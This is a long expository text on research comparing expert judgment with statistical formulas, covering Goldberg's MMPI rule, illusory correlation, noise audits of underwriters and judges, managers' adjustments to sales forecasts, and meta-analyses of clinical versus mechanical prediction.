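A weighted sum fails if one cue reverses the meaning of another. For example, heavy trading in a stock is supposed to be a good sign in a rising market and a bad sign in a falling one. If the two effects are equally strong and both kinds of market are equally common, trading volume has no effect on average, so a weighted sum cannot use it. Rorer reports that his institute had looked for such reversals for more than ten years and that stock market indicators were the only good examples it had found. Rules that consult the cues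 one after another also fitted less well than a weighted sum.

Rorer's simulation also weakens the sceptics' case. If a sum can imitate a rule made entirely of patterns, its success shows only that leaving patterns out usually makes little difference, and experts may still see patterns.

Whether any patterns are worth adding depends on outcomes, and the MMPI data gave clinicians a good chance to produce one. Goldberg had tested 65 patterns with almost no success, and he told Ganzach of quite a few unpublished, failed attempts to beat his rule with patterns. Ganzach found his own pattern, uneven scores within a group of scales, by studying the clinicians' judgments before he turned to the diagnoses.

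Hospital staff had seen the MMPI results of some of these patients, so the pattern might have reflected how staff read the test. To check this, Ganzach compared these patients with the 300 whose staff had not seen the results. Uneven psychotic scores predicted the diagnosis equally well in both groups, but uneven neurotic scores predicted it only in the second. Another pattern in the clinicians' judgments was unrelated to the diagnosis, so a pattern that experts use still has to be checked against outcomes.

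Adding the pattern raised the formula's correlation with the diagnosis by 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as the models of the clinicians had improved on the clinicians themselves. Ganzach argues that a gain this small can be worthwhile when a formula is used to make decisions about a large population, and that larger databases will make such patterns easier to find.

### Tests after Goldberg

The one published failure that Dawes knew of in 1979 came from banking. In 1976 Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of their judgments 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were very unevenly spread, with a few extreme values, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. After that,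 72% of the models beat the officers. The officers had presumably treated a difference between two extreme values differently from an equal difference between two ordinary ones, which a weighted sum of the original ratios cannot do.

Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, would have classified 80% of the firms correctly. He doesn't say how he chose it, and a ratio chosen after the bankruptcies were known would have had an advantage over the officers.

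Armstrong later collected every published comparison he could find between experts and models of them. The models were more accurate in eight of eleven, less accurate in one and tied in two. He calls the gains generally substantial. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that a model of the expert will improve judgments "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions. Dawes's table fits Camerer's description better, because four of its five gains were small (0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.06) and only the Illinois students' gain of 0.17 was large.

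Comparisons with equal weights are less favourable to the models. In 1993 Simester and Brodie fitted a formula to the sentences that 38 court judges in New Zealand had given to 67 sex offenders, and tested it on 22 of the cases. It predicted the sentences about as well as equal weights did. Equal weights require only a list of the right cues and their directions, with no study of the expert's past judgments.

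Armstrong therefore recommends models of experts only where records of the outcome are missing or poor. A clinic with several hundred recorded diagnoses would do better to fit a formula to those diagnoses. On Goldberg's patients, the typical model of a clinician scored 0.31, while the rule derived from recorded diagnoses scored 0.44.

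## 1967–2021: Noise, and why experience does not remove it

Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, cites six works from 1959 to 1994 that found neither training nor experience made clinical judgments more accurate. A psychologist with twenty years in practice might therefore predict no better than a student, despite having seen far more patients. Yet Dawes (1989), in *Experience and validity of clinical judgment*, noted that mental health experts often defend a diagnosis or prediction by citing their "years of experience" with a type of person, and that this is common in court.

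### What clinicians learn from their cases

People learn to predict by finding out whether they were right. Ruscio attributes clinicians' lack of improvement to how rarely they get immediate, clear and accurate feedback. Like the psychologist at the suicide prevention centre, a clinician may never learn the outcome, or may learn it years later, when she has forgotten what she based the judgment on.

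Some predictions change the outcome they predict. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. When they fell ill, he took it as evidence that he had a gift. A parole board has a milder version of this problem, because it never learns whether the men it keeps in prison would have reoffended.

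Even when psychologists learn the outcome promptly, hindsight can keep them from learning from it. After a suicide attempt, the patient's file seems full of warnings, and the psychologist may sincerely remember having been worried. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) cites experiments from the 1970s in which explaining this bias to people and telling them to resist it mostly didn't work. A written record, which Meehl proposed for other reasons, does not depend on anyone's memory.

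Experts also see a skewed sample of people. Suppose that 10% of patients with brain damage show a certain sign on a test, and that 5% of other patients show it too. In a hospital where one patient in ten has brain damage, 1,000 patients would divide like this:

| | Show the sign | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain damage | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No brain damage | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 55 patients who show the sign, only 10, or about 18%, have brain damage, even though the sign is twice as common among patients with brain damage as among those without it. A psychologist who based her diagnoses on the sign alone would classify 865 patients correctly, while one who never diagnosed brain damage would classify 900 correctly.

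Now suppose she trained on a neurology ward where half the patients had brain damage. Among 1,000 patients there, 50 with damage and 25 without it would show the sign, so 67% of the patients with the sign would have brain damage. She would have learned a rate that holds on the ward but not in the hospital, and more years on the ward would only have made her more confident in it.

### Signs that clinicians wrongly believed in

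The sign in this example is at least weakly related to brain damage. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed that clinicians can also agree on signs that are worthless. They studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which the clinician infers a patient's personality from the patient's drawing of a person. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey in which the two most widely used psychological tests were this one and the Rorschach test, in which the patient describes what he or she sees in inkblots.

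The Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing go with which symptoms and traits. According to Watts and colleagues, 91% said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had found that these signs did not work.

The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms, and the researchers paired them with the drawings at random, so no feature of the drawings was related to any symptom. Afterward, the students reported which features had gone with which symptoms. They named the same signs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for worry about manliness.

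The students can't have learned this from the drawings. They probably already believed it, since people associate eyes with suspicion and heads with intelligence long before they study psychology. The experiment shows that people can arrive at the same beliefs as clinicians without any valid evidence, although it doesn't prove that clinicians acquired theirs this way. Agreement among experienced clinicians is therefore poor evidence that a sign works.

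In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the study with the Rorschach test and signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Most clinicians listed responses such as feminine clothing as signs. Students who saw responses paired at random with descriptions of people reported the same signs.

Researchers also found illusory correlations with other materials. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, studied them with handwriting samples and made-up personality profiles. In 1976 Dowling and Graham paired scales from the MMPI, the personality questionnaire in Goldberg's studies, with ten statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates nevertheless reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course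 on the MMPI reported one for nine. The graduate students' course was not equivalent to years of practice, but knowing more about the test seems to have led them to expect more links.

A clinician with good grounds for linking eyes and suspiciousness should not give up the idea after a few dozen drawings that don't show the link. But by 1967 the published evidence already went against the signs, and clinicians still believed in them.

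Watts and colleagues trace such beliefs partly to the cases people notice. In the brain damage table, these are the ten patients in the top left cell, who have both the sign and the damage. To find out whether the sign predicts damage, we need all four cells, including the 855 patients who have neither. People do use the other cells to some extent. In a replication of an early experiment by Smedslund, they could tell apart data sets with the same number of cases in the top left cell. But people easily forget cases such as a suspicious patient who draws ordinary eyes.

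### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts are very good, however. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, found in the 1980s that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan. They imagined how it would play out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and replaced it only if they couldn't fix it. They could work this way because they had learned to recognise situations over more than a decade of fighting fires.

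While assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He read Meehl's book at this time, and it helped him make sense of what had happened.

The two men spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. People can develop this skill only if the environment contains reliable cues and they have a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. So does poker, because good players win more over time even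 though they lose many hands. Predicting the price of a particular stock fails the first, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

Kahneman and Klein compared these conditions with a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

| Real expertise | Poor performance | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
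| Chess masters | Clinical psychologists | Nurses |
| Astronomers | Psychiatrists | Physicians |
| Test pilots | Court judges | Auditors |
| Accountants | College admissions officers | |
| Grain inspectors | Personnel selectors | |
| Insurance analysts | Stockbrokers | |

Goldberg's trainees had quick feedback but weak cues, which may be why none of them matched his rule.

The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for most professions. Kahneman and Klein think people are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A professional who gets good feedback on one task may carry the resulting confidence over to another. For example, a psychotherapist who can tell how a patient will react in the next minute may also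 feel able to predict how the patient will be doing in five years.

Confidence is therefore a poor guide to when an expert should override a formula. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so several weak facts that all point the same way can make someone very sure. Making people justify their judgments doesn't necessarily help much. Ruscio had 112 students use personality test scores to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was, and told half of them they would have to justify their methods to other participants in a taped discussion. This improved how well their confidence matched their accuracy in some conditions, but had no effect on accuracy.

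### The case for the experts

Kahneman and Klein argue that the many studies in which formulas beat experts don't show that experts are inept. In the studies that followed Meehl's, researchers did not find clinicians missing a strong, obvious cue that the formula had detected. People usually find such cues with practice and quick feedback. Formulas won because the cues were weak, and a formula is better at detecting weak cues and applying them consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas also win when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, as with automatic trains at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses. There is a good deal of room for expert judgment between these two extremes.

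A useful formula also requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a set of similar cases, enough benefit to justify building it, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The Illinois parole tables did not meet the last requirement, because conditions changed within a few years.

Klein's colleagues also collected evidence of what experts know. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of the cues they used. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training programme.

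This is good evidence that experts can notice things that nobody has recorded. It is weaker evidence about their accuracy, because questions about memorable incidents can't show how often a nurse felt the same alarm about a healthy baby. Klein's field also tends to identify experts by their colleagues' opinions or by comparing them with less skilled people, while Meehl's followers compare experts with a formula. An experienced nurse could be much better than a new one and still less accurate than an equation that used her own observations.

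Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions. Researchers still disagree about how often a particular job meets those conditions.

### Fifty underwriters and one customer

Shanteau lists insurance analysts among the experts who perform well, but Kahneman's later work with an insurance company complicates this. The company's underwriters decided how much to charge each customer for a policy, and any of several could handle a given customer. Kahneman and his colleagues had them price the same invented customers separately and measured how much the prices varied.

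Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this a noise audit. They divide error into bias, which is how far judgments are off on average, and noise, which is how much judgments of the same case vary when they should agree. The two combine in a simple equation:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Suppose the right premium for a customer is $12,000 and five underwriters quote $9,000, $11,000, $13,000, $15,000 and $17,000. Their average is $13,000, so in thousands of dollars the bias is 1 and bias² is 1. The quotes are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 away from their average, so noise² is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8. They miss the right premium by 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the average squared error is 9, the sum of bias² and noise². If all five lowered their quotes by $1,000, the average squared error would fall from 9 to 8. If all five quoted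 $13,000, it would fall to 1.

An audit can measure noise without knowing the right premium, which might take years of claims to establish. Kahneman divides the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters by their average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives an illustration with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so they are 55% apart.

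That was also the typical gap at the company. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the median difference as 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%.

Underwriters' mistakes don't cancel out across customers, because the insurer loses money on policies priced too low and loses customers to competitors when it charges too much.

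Kahneman concluded that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk, according to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. If a fair premium is $2,000 for one customer and $200,000 for another, underwriters who differ by 55% will still charge the second customer far more. They may be good at telling large risks from small ones, as Shanteau's list suggests, and still disagree widely on price.

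Court judges vary about as much. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. This is unfair to the defendant even if the average sentence is right.

Some of this variation comes from people being stricter or more lenient in general, and some from people reacting differently to particular kinds of case. The same person can also decide differently in the morning and in the afternoon. A model of the expert removes this within-person variation, which lowers the consistency term in the lens equation. A fixed formula has none of this noise, but a language model can give different answers to the same question.

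Experience does little to reduce noise because people rarely see it at work. When an underwriter prices a customer, nobody else prices the same customer, so she never learns that a colleague would have charged almost twice as much. After twenty years she may be faster and more confident, but still have no reason to think that anyone would disagree.

Averaging four independent quotes halves the noise, but the company has to pay four underwriters, and any bias they share remains. A formula removes the noise more cheaply but can have its own bias. In the example above, an office where everyone charged $13,000 would have no noise but would still overcharge the customer by $1,000.

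## 1971–2009: Experts who knew more than the formula

A formula applies its rule consistently, but it can use only the facts it is given. Experts have an information advantage when they know relevant facts that the formula lacks. An underwriter may have heard that a customer's factory is about to close, and an intensive-care doctor may see that a patient looks worse than the charted measurements indicate. The clinicians in Goldberg's experiments judged the same test scores as the rule, so their lower accuracy shows little about experts who know more. In some later studies, extra information made experts more accurate than the formula, and in others it did not help them.

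### The Oregon admissions committee

In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes examined how a committee at the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology. The committee knew more about each applicant than grades and test scores, yet two of the usual variables, including grade average, each predicted later success better than its ratings did. Dawes concluded that the committee's attempts to assess other important qualities had made its judgments less valid.

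The committee may also have done worse than a single variable because it weighed grades and scores differently from one file to the next, even if the rest of the file did no harm. Under either explanation, the committee's other information did not make up for how it combined the facts.

Dawes also found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before the department adopted the cut-off, he tested it on the next year's applicants. According to Dawes and colleagues, he told the other committee members that they would see only applicants who had passed. He then secretly included any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that grades and scores did not show. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got a rating high enough for a chance of admission. For every applicant below the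 cut-off with a particular strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength.

Dawes deliberately searched for broken-leg cases and found none. But he was testing whether the cut-off agreed with the committee, which was a poor predictor. Nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done in graduate school.

In 1977 Goldberg told future applicants the formula, which was the average score on the Graduate Record Examination plus 100 times the grade average, and advised anyone below 950 not to apply. (Dawes and colleagues print the figure as 9.50, which must be a slip.) An applicant with an average test score of 560 and a grade average of 3.7 would score 930 and could save the $25 application fee. Some people called this dehumanising, but the psychology professors thought it was more honest than taking the fee.

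### What the parole interviewers went by

The Pennsylvania parole interviewers had each prisoner's record and also met him in person, but their ratings correlated at most 0.06 with how prisoners did on parole, compared with 0.22 for an equation that used three recorded facts. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) examined what the interviewers relied on.

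An interviewer spent five to ten minutes reading a typical file and relied on a summary by a case analyst, whose recommendation the interviewers followed in 90 to 97% of cases. Prisoners who seemed credible in the interview got better ratings, but behaviour in prison had the strongest influence. Prisoners who broke prison rules were more likely to break the rules of parole, for example by failing to report, but no more likely to be convicted of a new crime. The interviewers may have treated disobedience as a sign of danger. Carroll and colleagues add that the interviewers could instead have first refused parole as a punishment and then rated the prisoner's risk to match.

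The ratings may look less useful than they were because the board kept some high-risk prisoners in prison. But most of the men it first refused got parole at a later hearing, and the follow-up included 73% of the prisoners whom interviewers had rated as high risks, compared with 87% of the others. Losing about a quarter of the high risks would lower a correlation somewhat, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

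The board's researchers chose the equation's three facts from a list of about 15 and did not test the equation on new cases. If we count all 15 as predictors, the Wherry–Lord formula lowers the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.17. Assuming that everyone would succeed would have given at least as many correct predictions as the equation. The equation's advantage over the interviewers was in ranking the prisoners. A nine-item score that the federal parole authorities used ranked prisoners better, with a correlation of about 0.3 in both its original and validation samples.

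### Doctors with a page and doctors with a patient

In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, the pathologists could see more on the biopsy slides than they recorded for the formula, but the formula predicted survival better than they did. In a 1986 study of coronary disease, Lee and his colleagues gave doctors a one-page summary of each patient that included every fact the formula used, and the formula predicted better than the doctors did.

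Doctors did better when they could examine the patient. In a 1989 study by Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter, a critical-care fellow beat the APACHE-II severity score. In another 1989 study, Sutton found that doctors who had seen the patients diagnosed them better than Bayes' formula, which revises the probability of a disease as each new finding comes in.

Dawes and colleagues claim in a footnote that APACHE-III later did better than such doctors. They give no figures and cite a 1991 article by Knaus, Wagner and Lynn, the first two of whom had helped to develop APACHE. To show that the new score reversed the 1989 result, researchers would have to test it against the same kind of doctor, with the same access to the patient. The footnote gives more reason to think that formulas improve than that bedside knowledge is worthless.

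Intensive care may also suit experts. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are reliable cues and quick feedback, and an intensive-care doctor often learns within days whether a patient has lived. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (1993) compared four types of physician, and those with the most experience and expertise predicted best. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients they gave an 80% chance survived, but the more accurate groups were better at telling likely survivors from the rest. Among psychologists, by contrast, experience had made no difference to accuracy.

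### Half model, half manager

Businesses gave researchers better data on extra information because they make the same forecasts repeatedly and soon see the sales figures. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five forecasting situations in which managers and a simple statistical model each predicted the same outcome. The managers had what Blattberg and Hoch called inside information.

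One can isolate a manager's inside information by fitting a formula to the manager's forecasts using only the model's variables, as Goldberg did with his clinicians. Any part of the forecasts that the formula cannot reproduce counts as inside information if it correlates with sales. For Goldberg's typical clinician, the corresponding correlation was a negligible 0.08. Blattberg and Hoch found that the managers' intuition was valuable and that combining model and manager always beat using either alone.

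Combining the two raised R², the share of variance explained, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over whichever had done better alone. This implies an R² of about 0.56 for the better one and 0.65 for the combination. The gain held up in cross-validation. By comparison, replacing Goldberg's typical clinician with a model of that clinician raised R² by only about 0.02.

They also tested a simple rule, which was to average the two forecasts. Suppose the model's typical error is *a*, the manager's is *b*, and the two errors have a correlation of *r*. The average squared error of the combined forecast is

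(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 4

If the manager's errors are unrelated to the model's, the average of their forecasts is better than the model's alone as long as the manager's typical error is less than 1.73 times the model's. The limit falls to 1.30 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.11 times if the correlation is 0.8. A manager can be a worse forecaster than the model and still improve the forecast, provided he makes different mistakes. A manager who looks at the model's forecast first will tend to make the same mistakes as the model.

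Averaging is itself a mechanical method of prediction, since anyone with the two numbers gets the same answer. The manager supplies one of the numbers but does not decide how much it counts. Goldberg's trainees, who saw the rule's answer and made the final decision themselves, did worse than the rule.

Dawes and colleagues make their usual objection that the model might have beaten the manager if it had had the same facts. The objection matters less to a company whose inside information is not in any database.

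Inside information does not always help people in business predict better than a formula. In *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, Cox and Summers found that a simple regression model outpredicted experienced retail buyers. The buyers expected unusual sales to continue. When a coat sells three times as well as the others in its first week, some of the difference is usually luck, so its later sales will probably be closer to the average.

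### Changing a company's sales forecasts

Most companies have a computer forecast the sales of each product and a committee change the numbers that look wrong, rather than averaging two independent forecasts. Economic forecasters also adjust their models' forecasts. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that these adjustments improved the forecasts more often than not, with significant exceptions.

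Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, managers' adjustments to statistical forecasts increased accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

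*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper for this study, gives more detail on the four companies. Three made medicines, food and household products and forecast monthly, and their managers changed between 61% and 92% of the computer's forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and changed about one in ten. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast of 120 when a company sold 100 has an error of 20%. The last column gives the error of a naive forecast, which assumes that sales will be the same as in the previous period.

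| Managers' change | Forecasts | Computer | After the change | Same as last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 41% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 28% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 41% | 29% | 25% |

When the manufacturers' managers lowered a forecast, they beat both the computer and the naive forecast by a wide margin, so they seem to have had information the computer lacked. The retailer's managers also beat the computer when they lowered a forecast, but they would have done better by copying last week's sales, so their success came partly from the weakness of the formula they were correcting.

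When the manufacturers' managers raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20% to 18%, but the average error rose. A typical increase therefore helped slightly, while a few very bad ones pushed up the average. At the retailer, even the median error rose after increases, from 21% to 43%.

An adjustment in the wrong direction always makes a forecast worse, and one in the right direction can too if it is too large. If managers raise a computer's forecast from 1,000 to 1,200, they improve it only if the company sells more than 1,100. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size and counted how many went the right way. They also fitted an equation to find how much of each adjustment a company should have kept.

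| Managers' change | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction | Best share of the change to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% | 45% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% | 99% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% | 27% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% | 62% |

Fildes and colleagues interpret the size of a change as a sign of how reliable the managers' information was, since people with only a rumour make smaller changes. This is an assumption, because nobody recorded what the managers knew, but it fits the results. The comparison between large and small changes also involves the same managers, products and computer forecasts.

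The small adjustments were wrong more often, but they could not do much damage. When the researchers cancelled the smallest half of the adjustments, accuracy did not improve on later data held back for testing. Forbidding small adjustments will therefore mostly save managers' time.

The difference between increases and cuts probably comes from optimism, since the committees included people from sales and marketing. The retailer's results have another explanation, because in many periods its staff treated the forecast as a decision about how much stock to order. Someone who entered a forecast of 1,200 because empty shelves cost more than spare stock may have had a good idea of demand. Like the psychiatrist who kept low-risk patients in hospital, that person accounted for the consequences of error in the wrong place, by raising the forecast instead of the order.

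### When extra information helped

The Oregon committee and the parole interviewers had more information about almost every case than the formula used, but most of it was general impressions. Nobody had checked whether a prisoner who seems credible in an interview is less likely to commit another crime. The outcome was months or years away and depended on things nobody could know at the time, such as which old friends a parolee met in his first week out of prison.

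The manufacturers' managers were forecasting only one month ahead, and some of their extra information was about specific events with an obvious effect on sales, such as a price change or a promotion. The critical-care fellow was looking at the patient's present condition. In both settings the formula also left out something important, so an expert could add a good deal.

These conditions make an expert more likely to help but don't guarantee it. Managers at the same manufacturers, forecasting a month ahead with the same sort of information, raised some forecasts far too much. They may often have correctly expected a promotion to increase sales but misjudged by how much. Researchers later developed formal tests of whether an expert adds information to a particular algorithm.

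### Putting the expert's information into the formula

An expert's extra information stops being an advantage once it is added to the formula. Einhorn's formula used only pathologists' observations. In Pennsylvania, Carroll and colleagues tried the interviewers' ratings in their equations, and only three variables predicted a new conviction: the prisoner's age, the type of his original offence, and the interviewers' rating of his alcohol problems. The interviewers had noticed something useful, although their overall risk ratings did not reflect it.

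A sales manager's information can go into a formula in the same way. Suppose a company's records show that 40 past promotions raised sales by an average of 30% above the computer's forecast. When the computer forecasts 1,000 and the manager ticks a box for a promotion, the formula can use that average to raise the forecast to 1,300. The manager reports the promotion but doesn't have to estimate its effect. Without the records, a manager who remembers one spectacular promotion might raise the forecast to 1,600.

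The four companies could not easily do this because they had not kept the necessary records. Three of their systems had a place for notes, but managers used it too irregularly to explain their past adjustments from it. Fildes and colleagues found that the companies treated each event as unique.

If managers cannot or will not give their reasons, a company can put the adjustment itself into the formula and keep only the share that has proved useful. On data held back for testing, this improved the forecasts that the retailer's managers had raised. Their average error fell from 48% to 27%, which was also better than the computer's 30%. For the manufacturers, the error fell from 43% to 33%, but on this measure they would have done about as well by ignoring the increases and using the computer's forecasts, which had an error of 32%.

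This method gives the same weight to a rumour and a signed contract. Suppose a customer of one of the manufacturers orders 400 extra units, and the manager raises the forecast from 1,000 to 1,400. The order is a broken-leg case, and a formula that keeps 45% of every increase would add only 180 of the 400 units. A separate entry for confirmed orders would fix this case, but the formula would still discount any kind of event that nobody thought to list.

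Managers can also work around a fixed discount by asking for twice as much when they know the formula will keep less than half of an increase. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may distort their numbers in this way, or put less effort into them. The weights the company estimated from their old adjustments would then be wrong.

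## 1986–2013: What the pooled studies show

Intensive-care doctors and some sales managers improved on a formula, while the Oregon admissions committee and the Pennsylvania parole interviewers did worse than one. A meta-analysis can show how often each result occurs by collecting every study that meets stated rules and converting the results to a common scale. Earlier reviewers had only kept rough tallies. According to Grove and Meehl, the formula was clearly ahead in about three-fifths of the studies in these tallies, and the two methods were about level in the rest.

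### 136 studies and 617 comparisons

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the full version of the analysis that Grove and Meehl had summarised in 1996. Grove and his colleagues looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and gave results for at least one expert and one mechanical method. The 136 studies they found covered medical diagnosis, psychiatric treatment, job training, parole, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. Some of the experts were medical specialists, and others had no experience of the task.

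Many studies tested several experts against several formulas, so the 136 studies contained 617 comparisons. The researchers represented each study by its median difference so that studies with many comparisons would not count many times over. If one expert's predictions correlate 0.35 with the outcomes and three formulas score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the median difference is only 0.05 in favor of the formulas. But anyone choosing a formula for future use would pick the one that scored 0.50. If that formula predicted new cases as well, the median would understate what an institution could gain by using it.

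### What counted as a clear win

Some studies reported hit rates and others reported correlations. Grove and colleagues converted each hit rate p to arcsin √p and each correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), known as Fisher's z. On these scales, a given difference is about equally likely to arise by chance whether the scores are high or low. They counted a study as a clear win for one method if its converted score was at least 0.1 higher than the other's, a threshold that Grove and Meehl call somewhat arbitrary. For hit rates of 50% and 60%, the difference is 0.886 − 0.785 = 0.101, which just qualifies.

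| Expert's score | Formula's score needed for a clear win |
|---|---|
| 50% correct | 60% correct |
| 70% correct | 79% correct |
| 90% correct | 95% correct |
| Correlation of 0.20 | Correlation of 0.29 |
| Correlation of 0.50 | Correlation of 0.57 |

By this standard, the formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the expert did clearly better in eight (nearly 6% of the 136), and the two were about equal in the other 64. Meehl put the share favouring the clinician at "not more than 5 percent" in the 1996 preface to a reprint of his 1954 book, as quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

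Depending on how Grove and colleagues analysed the studies, the formula clearly outperformed the expert in 33% to 47% of them and did clearly worse in 6% to 16%. Even the lowest figure for the formula is about twice the highest figure for the expert.

Whether a comparison counts as a tie can also depend on whether the study reported hit rates or correlations. The hit rates of the Goldberg Rule and the typical clinician, 70% and 62%, differ by 0.085 on the arcsine scale, which is a tie. Their validity coefficients, 0.44 and 0.28, differ by 0.18 on Fisher's scale, which is a clear win for the rule. Some of the 64 ties might therefore have been wins, and some of the wins ties, if the original researchers had reported a different statistic.

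On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. If this is a relative gain, a formula would get 66 cases in 100 right where an expert gets 60. That difference would count as a tie, as would any formula score between about 50 and 70 against the same expert. The 64 ties may therefore include many modest advantages for one side or the other.

### Therapists, employers and colleges

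Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners. They took 92 results from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Overall, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. In the 48 results from studies that met the strictest standards, the gain was 13%. If this too is a relative gain, a formula would get about 68 cases right for every 60 that a clinician gets right.

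*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 studies of hiring and admissions, with 25 separate samples. The researchers accepted a study only if the experts had all the information used in the formula, and the experts often had more. They also left out formulas whose builders had picked the predictors by looking at the outcomes. Two samples had thousands of people, so the researchers gave each the weight of a typical sample. One of them, from the wartime US Navy, had 3,246 people but counted as 73 in the analysis of the formula.

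In the table below, the corrected columns show the formula's coefficient reduced to allow for overfitting. The first correction estimates how well the formula would do with the best possible weights for the population. The second estimates how well the weights calculated from the study's sample would do with new applicants.

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants |
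|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| College grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues report that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.28 for human judgment. With a stricter correction, the gain is 43%. A firm that has done one small study should expect a gain near 43%. A firm that keeps adding new employees' results and recalculating the weights can expect to move towards the higher figure.

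For promotion and for academic success other than grades, the stricter correction removes the formula's lead. But overfitting can't explain all of its lead in predicting job performance. In five of the nine samples, the formula averaged or added the scores with equal weights, so there were no weights to overfit. It beat the experts in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12.

The formula had the higher uncorrected coefficient in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later success and the formula 0.54. The result is uncertain with so few students, and one would expect an exception like it among 25 samples.

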